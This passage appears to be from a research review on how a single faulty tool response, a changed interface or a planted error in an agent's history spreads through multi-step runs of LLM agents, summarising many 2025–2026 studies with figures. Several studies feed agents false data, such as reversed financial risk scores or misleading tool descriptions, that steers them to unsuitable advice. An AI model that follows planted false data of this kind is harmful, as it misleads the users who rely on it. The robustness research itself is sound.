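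How information is presented also affects how much weight a model gives it. Zhao and colleagues took cases in which a misleading clue had led a confident model to abandon a correct answer, then extracted the clue and presented it again in different ways. Averaged over three models, the clue flipped the answer 49.8% of the time when it was presented as a tool result, and 19.1% when a caution limiting its authority was added. The rates would be lower in ordinary use, because the experiment included only questions on which a model had already abandoned a correct answer.

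### One outdated observation

The largest effect of a single altered response comes from Xiao and colleagues' household tasks. Their agent, Qwen3-14B, always output its most probable token. After a quarter of the original run's actions, the software gave it one faulty observation, and all later observations were accurate.

Of 75 tasks, the agent succeeded on 61 when every observation was correct, 54 when one observation was missing, 51 when one was a single action out of date, and 45 when one was two actions out of date. A single outdated description of the room lowered the success rate by up to 21 percentage points. The tasks included ones the agent had originally failed, so a harmless change to the text should have produced about as many new successes as new failures.

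As on HotpotQA, the fluent wrong text did more harm than the missing text. The agent has a reason to look again after a blank response, but an old description of the room reads like a normal observation. The loss was larger than in the question-answering studies, possibly because the model was small, it could not answer from memory, and its mistaken actions changed what it saw next.

### When checking again helps and when it hurts

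Xiao and colleagues also tested repairs. At a chosen delay after the faulty observation, they split the run into two copies and intervened in one. The main intervention was a refresh, which made the agent look around again and added the result to its context.

Among the 93 tasks that the agent had originally completed, an immediate refresh after an outdated observation raised success by 7.5 percentage points (95% interval −3.2 to +18.3). Refreshing one action later raised it by 11.8 points, turning 15 failures into successes and 4 successes into failures. Refreshing helped 14 points more after an outdated observation than after a correct one, both immediately and after a delay of four actions. The errors were therefore still repairable several steps later, as expected when few household actions are irreversible.

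Refreshing also did harm when the observation was already correct. Across all 106 tasks, it rescued 2 of these runs and spoiled 6, a net loss of 3.8 percentage points. After an outdated observation, it rescued 17 and spoiled 10, a net gain of 6.6 points. On these estimates, always refreshing would help overall only if more than about 36% of runs had an outdated observation. Both net effects are uncertain enough that they could be zero, but the number of spoiled runs in the two groups shows that an extra observation can make a run fail even when it is accurate.

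To find out why refreshing works, a further experiment on 67 tasks compared an ordinary refresh with one that hid the result from the agent, and with a prompt to replan from what the agent had already read. The changes in success rate, in percentage points, were as follows.

| | Correct observation, immediate intervention | Outdated observation, intervention four actions later |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh | −9.0 | +13.4 |
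| Refresh with the result hidden | −6.0 | +10.5 |
| Replan | −14.9 | +1.5 |

Replanning did the most harm to runs with correct information and barely helped those with outdated information, which makes sense if the agent was replanning from the same false description. The hidden refresh rescued eight of the ten runs that the ordinary refresh rescued, which is harder to explain because the agent learned nothing new about the room. The extra action may have broken a repetitive pattern, but a request to replan also interrupts the agent and did little for runs with outdated information.

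Since refreshing can help or hurt, Xiao and colleagues trained a small program to decide when to do it by predicting the chance of success with and without a refresh. On the 75 tasks, the program raised success after an observation that was two actions old from 60.0% to 69.3%, recovering less than half of the loss. It did not intervene in any run with correct observations. A simpler program that refreshed equally often, whenever something looked wrong, did almost as well over all conditions, and the difference could be due to chance.

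Written advice has also had mixed results. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected tool errors while agents managed files and issues in GitLab, a service for software projects. Advice on how to recover changed success by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 points in three comparisons with a neutral reminder, though missing results leave the last two inconclusive. With revised instructions, agents reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs on related tasks, versus 142 of 192 with neutral feedback. The gain came from GPT-4o mini, because the stronger models already completed the recoverable tasks.

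### False data on every turn

In the experiments above, the tools went back to returning accurate data after the altered response. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) kept supplying false data, so its results show the effect of repeated exposure and are weaker evidence of how far one bad response spreads. They are still useful here because the study separated the direct effect of false data from the effect carried forward through memory.

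The study replayed 23-turn financial-advice conversations with 10 users, running each with true data and again with false data. The agent recommended shares from a list of ten companies, each with a risk score from 1 (safe) to 5 (speculative). In the false version, the scores were reversed, other figures and news headlines supported the reversed scores, and the list gained a risky investment fund presented as safe. For one cautious user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde and ExxonMobil with true data, and Simon Property, 3M and Amazon with false data. It followed the same rule both times, picking shares with a score of 2 or lower.

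Wu and colleagues tested seven models, and *Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the study, covers eight. With false data, the models gave advice that was too risky for the user in 65–99% of turns. Much of that would have happened anyway, since the rate in the seven-model version was already 46–78% with true data. This was partly because the short list contained few safe shares.

NDCG, a common measure of recommendation quality, hardly changed; Claude's score went from 0.744 to 0.723. NDCG is higher when the most useful items are near the top of the list, and here usefulness meant investment value, regardless of the user's tolerance for risk. Replacing a safe share with an equally valuable risky one therefore did not lower the score. When Wu and colleagues gave unsuitable shares a value of zero, the drop was larger, from 0.467 to 0.290.

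The agent started each turn afresh with a short memory of the user's risk tolerance, goals, constraints and recent choices, so the experiment could separate the direct effect of false data from its effect through memory. In one condition, the agent received false data, but its memory was reset each turn to the version from the true-data conversation. In another, it received true data with the memory from the false-data conversation. "Drift" in the table is the average difference between an agent's recommendations and those in the original true-data conversation, starting at 0 for identical lists.

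| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Turns with unsuitable advice | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| True data, unaffected memory | 78.3% | 0.174 (on a rerun) |
| False data, unaffected memory | 94.8% | 0.314 |
| True data, affected memory | 83.0% | 0.186 |
| False data, affected memory | 92.6% | 0.384 |

In *Sell Me This Stock*, false data in the current turn alone raised the violation rate by 16.5 points over true data, while affected memory alone raised it by 4.7 and both together by 14.3. The direct effect was therefore much larger, but memory may have carried some harm into turns with true data. The paper also reports that false data in the current turn alone produces 95% of the violations, which overstates its effect because conversations with true data had 85% as many violations as those with false data. For drift, affected memory alone gave 0.186, barely more than the 0.174 from rerunning the conversation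 unchanged.

The differences also didn't build up over the conversation. In five of the seven models, average drift was slightly smaller in the second half than in the first. The agents kept giving bad advice because they kept receiving bad data. But the design left little room for errors to compound, since the agents' memory was short and the users' messages didn't depend on what the agent had recommended. More of the damage could persist into later turns if the agent kept the whole conversation in its context or if the user acted on the advice.

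Noticing the false data didn't help. Claude remarked on the reversed scores in about 2% of turns but still recommended the same shares. *Sell Me This Stock* also describes a check against the model's own knowledge, which flagged the false data in 99–100% of turns but didn't make the advice more suitable overall. Asking the agent to verify its work failed because the agent checked that work against the same false data.

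In the version closest to a one-off change, only some turns, chosen at random, had false data. With Claude, false data in a quarter of turns raised the violation rate by 3.9 points. If the harm stayed within those turns, the expected increase would be 3.6 points, a quarter of the full 14.3-point increase. False data in half the turns raised the rate by 12.6 points, well above the expected 7.2. That could be chance, since there were only ten users, or the harm could have spread to turns with true data. Counting violations separately in true-data turns that followed a false-data turn would distinguish the two explanations.

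## Experiments that change the interface or the instructions for the whole run

When a change lasts for the whole run, such as a new date format, the agent encounters it at every relevant step. This gives the agent more chances to make a mistake, but also more chances to notice the change and work around it. Altered instructions have a similar effect because they stay in the prompt and the model processes them again before each action.

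### One bad call or every call

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) directly compared one-off and standing faults. Each of its 400 tasks took at least five tool calls, for example to look up a share price and convert it into euros. In each task, one tool returned either an error message or a plausible wrong value, on the first call only or on every call. These were the success rates for four of the nine models:

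| | No fault | Error, first call | Error, every call | Wrong value, first call | Wrong value, every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% | 22.8% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.3% | 18.8% | 3.3% | 2.3% |

A lasting error did much more damage than a single one, because retrying no longer worked. The agent had to find another tool or, in the quarter of tasks with no alternative, stop and report the problem. A lasting wrong value did about as much damage as a single one. Agents probably rarely called the tool again, since nothing prompted them to, so it rarely mattered whether a second call would have returned the right value. Success was also so low after one wrong value that it could hardly fall further.

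These losses are far larger than on HotpotQA, where agents recovered from 87.5% of altered responses. In Zhu and colleagues' tasks, later calls depend on earlier outputs, so a wrong value spreads unless the agent repeats the call or checks the value with another tool. A prompt that warned about tool failures raised Gemini's success after a single wrong value from 6.8% to 43.3% and Claude's from 5.8% to 27.8%, with little change on tasks without faults. The instruction to check every result in Kraishan's experiment had no such effect.

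Most faults that users report are permanent. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, classified bug reports and code changes from 1,774 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of the faults whose duration they could classify, 91.3% were permanent and 0.75% affected a single call. Bug reports exaggerate the difference, because people are less likely to report a fault that disappears.

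When Iannillo and colleagues injected faults in these proportions, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The loss was 19% on a unit-conversion task with few calls and 82% on a national-parks task with a long chain of calls. This is consistent with repeated exposure adding to the damage, but the tasks also differ in other ways. All but 9 of the 1,905 faults were permanent, so the experiment can't show how much milder one-off faults would have been.

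Some lasting changes produce no error or odd-looking value. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes two versions of GitHub's MCP server that both accept a request to create a code repository when only a name is specified. Version 1.3 makes the repository public, and version 1.4 makes it private. If an agent expects the newer behavior but its request reaches a version 1.3 server, it will publish code that was meant to be private.

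### Twelve kinds of change

Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of changes that last the whole run in AgentPerturb. They altered the user's request, the task procedures, the conversation history or the tool descriptions. Each alteration removed needed information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error, which gives 12 combinations. A language model checked that every altered task kept its original goal and could still be completed, even if the agent sometimes had to ask the user for a missing detail.

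Ten models attempted 25 tasks from Toolathlon and 25 from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each model ran every task once unaltered and once with each of the 12 changes. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%.

Models with similar skills could lose very different amounts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on a general capability index, but they lost 4.4% and 46.6% respectively on APEX-Agents. A model's loss on one benchmark was also a poor predictor of its loss on the other. Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% on APEX-Agents, the least of any model, and 28.1% on Toolathlon.

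Which changes did the most damage also depended on the benchmark. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other change. On APEX-Agents, several changes did similar damage, with errors in the procedures doing slightly more than the rest. APEX-Agents has no earlier conversations, so the software generated them before altering them. Unless the unaltered runs contained the same generated conversations, some of the loss may come from the extra text.

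Each unaltered score comes from only 25 runs, so one success changes a Toolathlon score by four percentage points. Hunyuan-3-High completed 4 of the 25 unaltered Toolathlon tasks (16%) and 8.3% of the altered ones, a relative loss of 48.1%. One fewer success on the unaltered tasks would have made the loss 31%, and one more would have made it 58%.

Chance could easily produce a loss like DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. The model completed 7 of the unaltered Toolathlon tasks, then succeeded in 76% of the altered runs of those seven, failing 20 of about 84. If it had a 76% chance on each task with or without alterations, it would complete all seven in one unaltered attempt about 15% of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the overall result, since all ten models did worse with alterations on both benchmarks.

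### Typical runs and runaway runs

The alterations hardly changed the length of a typical run. For Hunyuan-3-High, Xu and colleagues divided the number of tool calls, turns and tokens in each altered run by the number in the matching unaltered run. The median ratios for each type of alteration and each altered source were all between 0.82 and 1.11.

When the alteration introduced an error or affected the conversation history, the mean ratio for input tokens was close to 2, with a standard deviation close to 6, even though the medians were below 1. A few runs with very large increases in token use can produce this pattern. For example, if 97 of 100 runs use as many tokens as before and the other 3 use 34 times as many, the mean ratio is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 5.6.

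The model receives the whole history again at every step, so when that history makes up most of the prompt, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run that uses 34 times as many input tokens could therefore have only about six times as many steps. Even among successful runs, Hunyuan's altered runs used 73% more tokens on average than its unaltered runs, although the median barely changed.

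Xu and colleagues describe one altered run in which a misleading interface added steps. The conversation history named a directory that didn't exist, a search tool that wasn't available and the wrong tool for reading documents. It also included advice to check the real tool definitions, but the agent guessed at argument formats instead. No guess worked until step 6, whereas in the unaltered run the agent made the same call at step 2. The agent sent more malformed commands at steps 15 and 21. Its final answer was wrong because of a different alteration in the history, so the interface errors mainly slowed the run.

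Repeated attempts can also follow a one-off fault. In Kraishan's experiment, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after a fault in up to 22.2% of trials, depending on the group. They rarely repeated a call with identical arguments, so software that stops only exact repeats would miss most of these sequences.

It's less clear how many of Hunyuan's runaway runs the alterations caused. An average of ratios exaggerates increases, because a loop in the altered run can push the ratio to 34, while a loop in the unaltered run can only bring it closer to 0. The average would usually exceed 1 even if both runs were unaltered. A small control group can also miss rare loops. Hunyuan completed 16 unaltered APEX-Agents tasks, and if 3% of runs looped with or without an alteration, 16 runs would contain no loop 61% of the time. Repeating the unaltered runs would show how often loops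 occur without an alteration.

### False tool descriptions

Xu and colleagues also compared how different tool edits affected Hunyuan-3-High on APEX-Agents. The smallest edit, replacing a description, did the most damage, so the damage did not grow with the size of the edit.

| Edit | Runs | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a tool's description | 19 | 21.1 points |
| Change a tool's list of allowed options | 6 | 16.7 points |
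| Add a tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 points |
| Remove a tool from the list | 19 | 5.3 points |

For example, one false description said that a tool for reading text files worked only with certain file types. An agent that follows this description may avoid the tool when it needs it, and will get no error message showing the mistake. A call to a nonexistent tool, by contrast, fails immediately. Successful runs with replaced descriptions also used about 98,000 more tokens on average than successful unaltered runs.

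The evidence for this ranking is weak. The 21.1-point fall is a net loss of four successes in 19 runs, and each of the other falls is a net loss of one. Chance could explain the difference, and so could task difficulty, because the edits affected different tasks.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tool servers that change between versions, describes a case with a similar mechanism. An agent had to find train tickets between two cities. With the original tool descriptions, it searched for all trains between the cities and got a perfect score. A new parameter description included an instruction to look up station codes first. The agent did so but then searched only between one pair of stations, so its results were incomplete and its score fell. Each call could succeed without revealing that trains were missing.

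### What the failing agents wrote

To see how alterations lead to failure, Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task but had completed the unaltered version. In 27 of them, the agent never wrote that a value, conclusion or answer might be wrong. It expressed passing doubt in two. In the remaining run, it clearly identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or checking the source again. The agent did not suggest in any run that its instructions, context or tools might be faulty. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later reasoning and the final answer.

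Another of their cases shows how missing information can affect what an agent looks for. The task was to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The buyer was valued at 17.1 times its earnings and was paying 4.5 times earnings for a company that earned $466 million. The correct answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. The alteration removed the 17.1 from notes in the conversation history but left it in two places in a slide deck the agent could read.

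The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure, which its procedure mentioned. The user had also asked it to hold the buyer's valuation multiples constant, but the agent dismissed this as irrelevant. It then multiplied 4.5 by 466 and answered $2,097 million. Every number it used was correct, so rechecking them wouldn't have revealed the mistake. The agent needed to ask why the user had mentioned the buyer's multiples.

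Xu and colleagues chose only failures, so the 30 runs can't show how often noticing a problem leads to recovery. An agent may also have doubts that it doesn't write down. The audit also leaves out most of this model's loss on APEX-Agents. The model's score there fell by 41 points over 300 runs, equivalent to losing about 120 complete successes, but only ten of the audited failures are from that benchmark. Partial credit may account for some of the remaining loss.

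### New formats and new wording

Changing the data format did little damage in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments. They gave 15 models airline tasks from τ-bench with a modified interface. The field "flight_number" became "flightNumber", "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", "confirmed" became "CONFIRMED", and the software wrapped each response in an extra layer of data. It also renamed the tools' inputs and translated the agent's calls back before running them, so calls in the new style worked.

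Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy with the changes divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and somewhat lower, but still high, on GAIA. The changes may have done little harm because they were consistent: the agent saw the new names in the tool definitions from the start, and its context contained no responses in the old format. A real update could be harder to handle if the agent had saved notes or written code that used the old names. The researchers say their tests don't yet cover database restructuring, new tool versions or shifting document layouts.

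Their test of tool failures also produced high scores, but it was easier than its 20% chance of a fault on each call suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times before returning an error to the agent, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would therefore receive a fault on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1%, of calls. In a run with ten calls, it would receive none 81% of the time.

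Rewording the request had much more varied effects. GPT-4o rewrote each request five times as a hurried user might, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench allows only a few valid sequences of tool calls, which limits the harm from a misreading. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead to a different web search and change the rest of the run.

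That would be an example of compounding, but accuracy scores alone can't confirm it. A rewritten request may also have lost information. One published rewrite turns a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands into one about "the capital city where eiffel tower is". The two questions have the same answer only because the tower is in the capital. With a landmark in another city, the rewritten question would have made no sense.

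On GAIA, the format test also changed the question itself by lowercasing it, changing its date format or adding phrases such as "Thank you". Scores on that test stayed high, so agents seem to handle superficial changes to a question better than new wording.

### Reworded questions and later drift

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested that difference more directly. It altered the questions rather than the tool responses, and used short tasks: arithmetic word problems, competition mathematics and HotpotQA. Ten models answered in two setups, one with only step-by-step reasoning and one with actions and observations. Some changes rephrased the question or replaced a few words with synonyms. Others reordered it, changed its layout or added an irrelevant sentence.

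For each kind of change, Zhang and Guo counted how often the agent's answer differed from its answer to the original question. After they matched rewordings with other changes by how much text had changed, rewording altered the answer 19.7 percentage points more often. Without the Qwen models, the difference was 11.1 points. Rewording altered the answer more often in 64 of 68 combinations of model, task and setup.

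Some of these differences may come from poor rewording. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote most of the reworded questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model checked whether their meaning had changed. When a different model rejudged a sample of 1,486 decisions, rewording had the larger effect in only 20 of 36 combinations.

Zhang and Guo then tracked the effect step by step in 1,800 runs by another model, Qwen2.5-14B. Rewording usually left the first action unchanged, but from the second step on, the agent's written reasoning was less similar to the original run than it was after a change of layout or order. The gap in similarity was 0.056 at step two, 0.093 at step three and 0.088 at step four. Rewording also lengthened the stretch of steps that no longer matched the original run by an average of 0.17 steps.

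Zhang and Guo call this pattern stealth divergence and use it to explain why rewording changes more answers. But for Qwen2.5-14B, rewording changed only slightly more answers than the other alterations did, by an average of 1.1 points in the four combinations where Zhang and Guo expected a clear effect and 0.4 points in two others. The paths in these runs therefore diverged with little sign of a matching rise in changed answers.

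The longer stretch also did not appear consistently in the main group of ten models. Among runs whose answers changed, rewording lengthened the stretch by 0.38 steps on arithmetic problems and 0.04 steps on competition mathematics, and shortened it by 0.17 steps on HotpotQA. Only the arithmetic result was distinguishable from zero.

Lasting drift also doesn't prove that an early difference caused the later ones. The reworded question stays in the prompt, so it can affect the fourth step directly as well as through the first three. The same problem affects any experiment that leaves altered instructions or tool descriptions in place. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could restore the original wording after the first step, keep the agent's own text and let the run continue. If the drift persisted, the agent's earlier text would be causing it, but if it faded, the altered wording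 had probably been causing it at each step.

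## Experiments that plant errors in an agent's own history

After an agent misreads a tool response, the mistake stays in its own text even if the tool returns to normal. The agent may then build on the wrong value without making further mistakes. It may also make new mistakes because its history contains old ones, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The formula $p^n$ assumes that old mistakes don't cause new ones. To test this assumption, researchers write errors into a model's history and measure what it does next.

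### Three turns of a running sum

Sinha and colleagues presented the best-known of these experiments at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The experiment uses the same dictionary of words and numbers as their list-adding test, but the model receives one word per turn and reports the running total each time. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, because the dictionary stays in the prompt and each word determines which number to add.

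Suppose "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, and the experimenter changes the model's second answer from 57 to 67.

| Turn | Word | True total | Total in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm (88) | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach (−31) | 57 | 67 (planted error) |
| 3 | doubt (−64) | −7 | the model answers |

If the model answers 3, it has correctly added −64 to 67. The total is wrong, but the turn counts as correct because turn accuracy measures only the change from the previous total. If the model answers 13, it has made a new error, and only an answer like this is evidence of self-conditioning. The definition of turn accuracy, taken literally, would also count −7 as an error, even though that answer would correct the total. Task accuracy is a separate measure that requires every total so far to be right, so this run fails on it from turn 2 onwards whatever the model answers.

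### Long conversations and earlier mistakes

The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation went on. The models were almost perfect at looking up words or adding pairs of numbers when they didn't have to keep a total, so the hard part was keeping the total up to date.

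A model's accuracy might fall during a conversation because the history gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every past answer was correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduced accuracy. At that same turn, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, so the errors caused additional loss.

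Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no better at coping with errors in their history. With a correct history, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100, but they too got worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce likely continuations of a text. After many wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at continuing patterns.

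The loss was greatest when the history contained the most errors. One mistake in 50 steps makes a history only 2% wrong, so these results apply less to a single early error than to a run that is already going badly.

Gemma3-12B kept an accurate total for longer when it saw only the most recent turns, which contain all the information this task requires. An agent that has to remember a refund policy from 40 steps earlier couldn't discard its history so freely.

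### What self-conditioning does to the success rate

If a single error ruins a run, self-conditioning doesn't change the success rate. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake and a 10% chance at each step afterwards. Its chance of completing 100 steps without error is 37%, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%, because the higher rate applies only after a mistake. But the average number of errors per run rises from 1 to 4.3. Self-conditioning matters mainly when the agent could still recover, because it then has more errors to repair.

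This affects how to read Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They gave models repetitive tasks, such as replacing each letter of a string with the next one in the alphabet or adding two long numbers, and counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right. On all 19 combinations of model and task, the success rate didn't follow $p^n$ but stayed high for short strings and then collapsed faster than an exponential. For a string of $N$ positions, they fitted

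$$P(\text{all correct}) = \exp(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1})$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the error rate for very short strings, and $\alpha$ is the factor by which the rate grows with each added position. The fitted values of $\alpha$ ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. At $\alpha = 1.01$, the error rate per position doubles about every 70 positions.

Hou and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. But a completely correct answer contains no errors, so earlier errors causing later ones can't explain why correct answers become so rare. Longer strings might make every position harder. Hou and colleagues planted no errors, and they say the mechanism remains open. On a task from quantum physics, splitting each problem in two raised the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 50% chance of a correct answer from about 80 positions to 136, but that would happen under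 either explanation.

### One wrong number that stays

A planted error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records without reasoning first. For each record, the model added two numbers, checked whether it had seen the record's code before, and wrote down how many records it had processed. Without planted errors, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

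Serval then changed one past count in the model's history to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, and the error neither grew nor shrank. By Sinha and colleagues' measure, the model would have been right on every later turn. When a message with the true count preceded each later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

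In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed MD5, a standard digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. In each failed run, a single original error corrupted everything after it. Most of these errors came from losing track of the current state, for example by skipping a step, and few were arithmetic mistakes.

Serval also found that irrelevant text can cause the original error. With a block of it before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs on each of two machines. On one machine, 63% of counts were wrong. The same text had little or no effect on the additions, which don't depend on earlier answers. Similarly, adding a long banner to a tool response could make an agent lose track of a number it is carrying forward, even if it still reads the response correctly.

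A single correction did not reliably fix the count while the irrelevant text continued. In a shorter test of 200 steps, 15 runs received one reminder of the true count right after their first error. Four recovered and stayed correct, four recovered but later went wrong again, five never returned to the true count, and two recovered only briefly or ended too soon to tell. When the reminder came before every record, none of the 20 runs lost count, compared with 19 of 20 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder.

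Errors can become more frequent even when the history contains no earlier mistakes. Serval looked only at steps where the model had made no errors so far and counted mistakes in recognizing repeated codes. On one machine, the model made 3 such mistakes in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 steps after it. The counts are small, but the rise was almost the same on the second machine. After step 200, the model had more codes to remember and a longer conversation to search.

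### Does reasoning before answering help?

In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The software deleted the reasoning from previous turns, and the new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. All the words were still in the conversation, so a model could recompute the total from them instead of relying on an old one.

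Gemma3 models prompted to write out their steps still self-conditioned, making more errors when their history contained faulty worked steps. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may make reasoning models less inclined to continue a pattern of errors.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many words a model could add up in a single reply. In the 2025 list-adding test, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. These figures don't measure self-conditioning, because the model has no earlier answers to read.

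Later work shows that reasoning models can still be misled by mistakes in their context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 of them problems together with one or two wrong solutions written by open-weight models. The prompt told each model to check the solutions before writing its own. These were the success rates on 13 difficult problems from a 2025 mathematics competition:

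| | No solution shown | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The strongest models lost little, and on some other problem sets they lost nothing. The open models usually lost much more, even when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. Their new attempts at a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24 were also structurally closer to the wrong solution than attempts made without it.

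Qwen3-32B reasoned in this test too, so reasoning doesn't always protect a model from errors in its context. The result may differ from the running sum because a model can reuse the approach from a wrong solution to the same problem, whereas each turn of the sum adds a new word. An agent retrying a failed step is more like the model that reads a wrong solution.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) presented mistakes as either the model's own earlier answers or a user's suggestions. They report losses of 38% on spatial reasoning problems and 40% on coding for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In smaller models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. The simulated user never said that an answer was wrong, so the models had less reason to change their answers than an agent that receives an error message.

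### Running each step without a history

If errors in the history cause new ones, software could remove the history. Pushkin and Abbé did this with a checkers puzzle by showing the model only the current board. This made self-conditioning impossible, but the model still failed on the hard moves, often because it miscounted a long row of identical pieces when copying the board.

With 15 pieces on each side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. The paper's method, LEAD, takes advantage of this by pooling overlapping eight-move predictions. GPT-5.2 always completed the same puzzle with LEAD, but never did when it made isolated moves and voted on each one.

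Pushkin and Abbé also report that when GPT-5.2 got the first of the eight moves right, it usually got the rest right. They call this positive conditioning, but they didn't plant correct or incorrect moves. A wrong first board makes the later boards wrong even if the model makes no new mistakes, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that a correct move makes the next one more likely.

### From sums to tool use

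Agents get feedback that the running-sum model doesn't. Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it, usually because the agent kept repeating a mistake. These shares don't estimate how many failures self-conditioning caused, because an agent can also repeat a mistake when it still holds the same false belief or still faces the same obstacle.

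An error message doesn't always stop an agent from repeating a bad tool call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Given four possible actions, the models assigned a 6% probability to a bad call before trying it. After the call and its error message entered the history, that probability rose to 54%. Replacing the error message with a neutral one had much the same effect, so most of the increase came from the text of the call. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase. Deleting the attempt altogether led to more exact repeats, since it put the model back in the situation that had produced the bad call.

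Larger models may make better use of error messages. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which introduced the Toolathlon benchmark, found no significant correlation between how often a model's tool calls failed and how many tasks it completed. Most models did worse in runs with failed calls, but those runs may have involved harder tasks.

A false tool response also differs from a planted mistake because it appears to come from outside the model. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a wrong claim into a model's own reasoning and asked it to check the work. In other runs, they repeated the claim word for word as a tool response, a user message or an entry in memory. Claude Sonnet 4 explicitly rejected wrong arithmetic in 53% of cases when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, and in 90% with the tool label. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 40% to 87%. For Llama-3.3-70B,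 it rose only from 0% to 3% with the tool label but reached 87% with the memory label.

Repeating the claim also draws attention to it, which accounts for some of the increase. Final answers didn't become more accurate, because models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. The refund agent may therefore be more likely to challenge a date from the order tool than its own statement that the purchase is 47 days old. But the models in this experiment were told to look for errors and could check the arithmetic themselves. An agent that receives a plausible wrong date may have no such instruction and no way to check it.

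### When the environment also contains the error

In the running sum, correcting the history removes the error completely. But an agent may also have saved the wrong value in a database, where editing the conversation won't change it. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026). The agents had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up values with tools and saving them. They started from 319 saved points at which another model had stored a wrong value. The researchers edited the history, left the stored value wrong, and measured how many of the next few unfinished or incorrect entries the agent got right.

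| History | Entries right |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error visible | 50.1% |
| Original plus a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Original plus a note giving the error and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Edited to show that the agent had saved the correct value | 43.7% |

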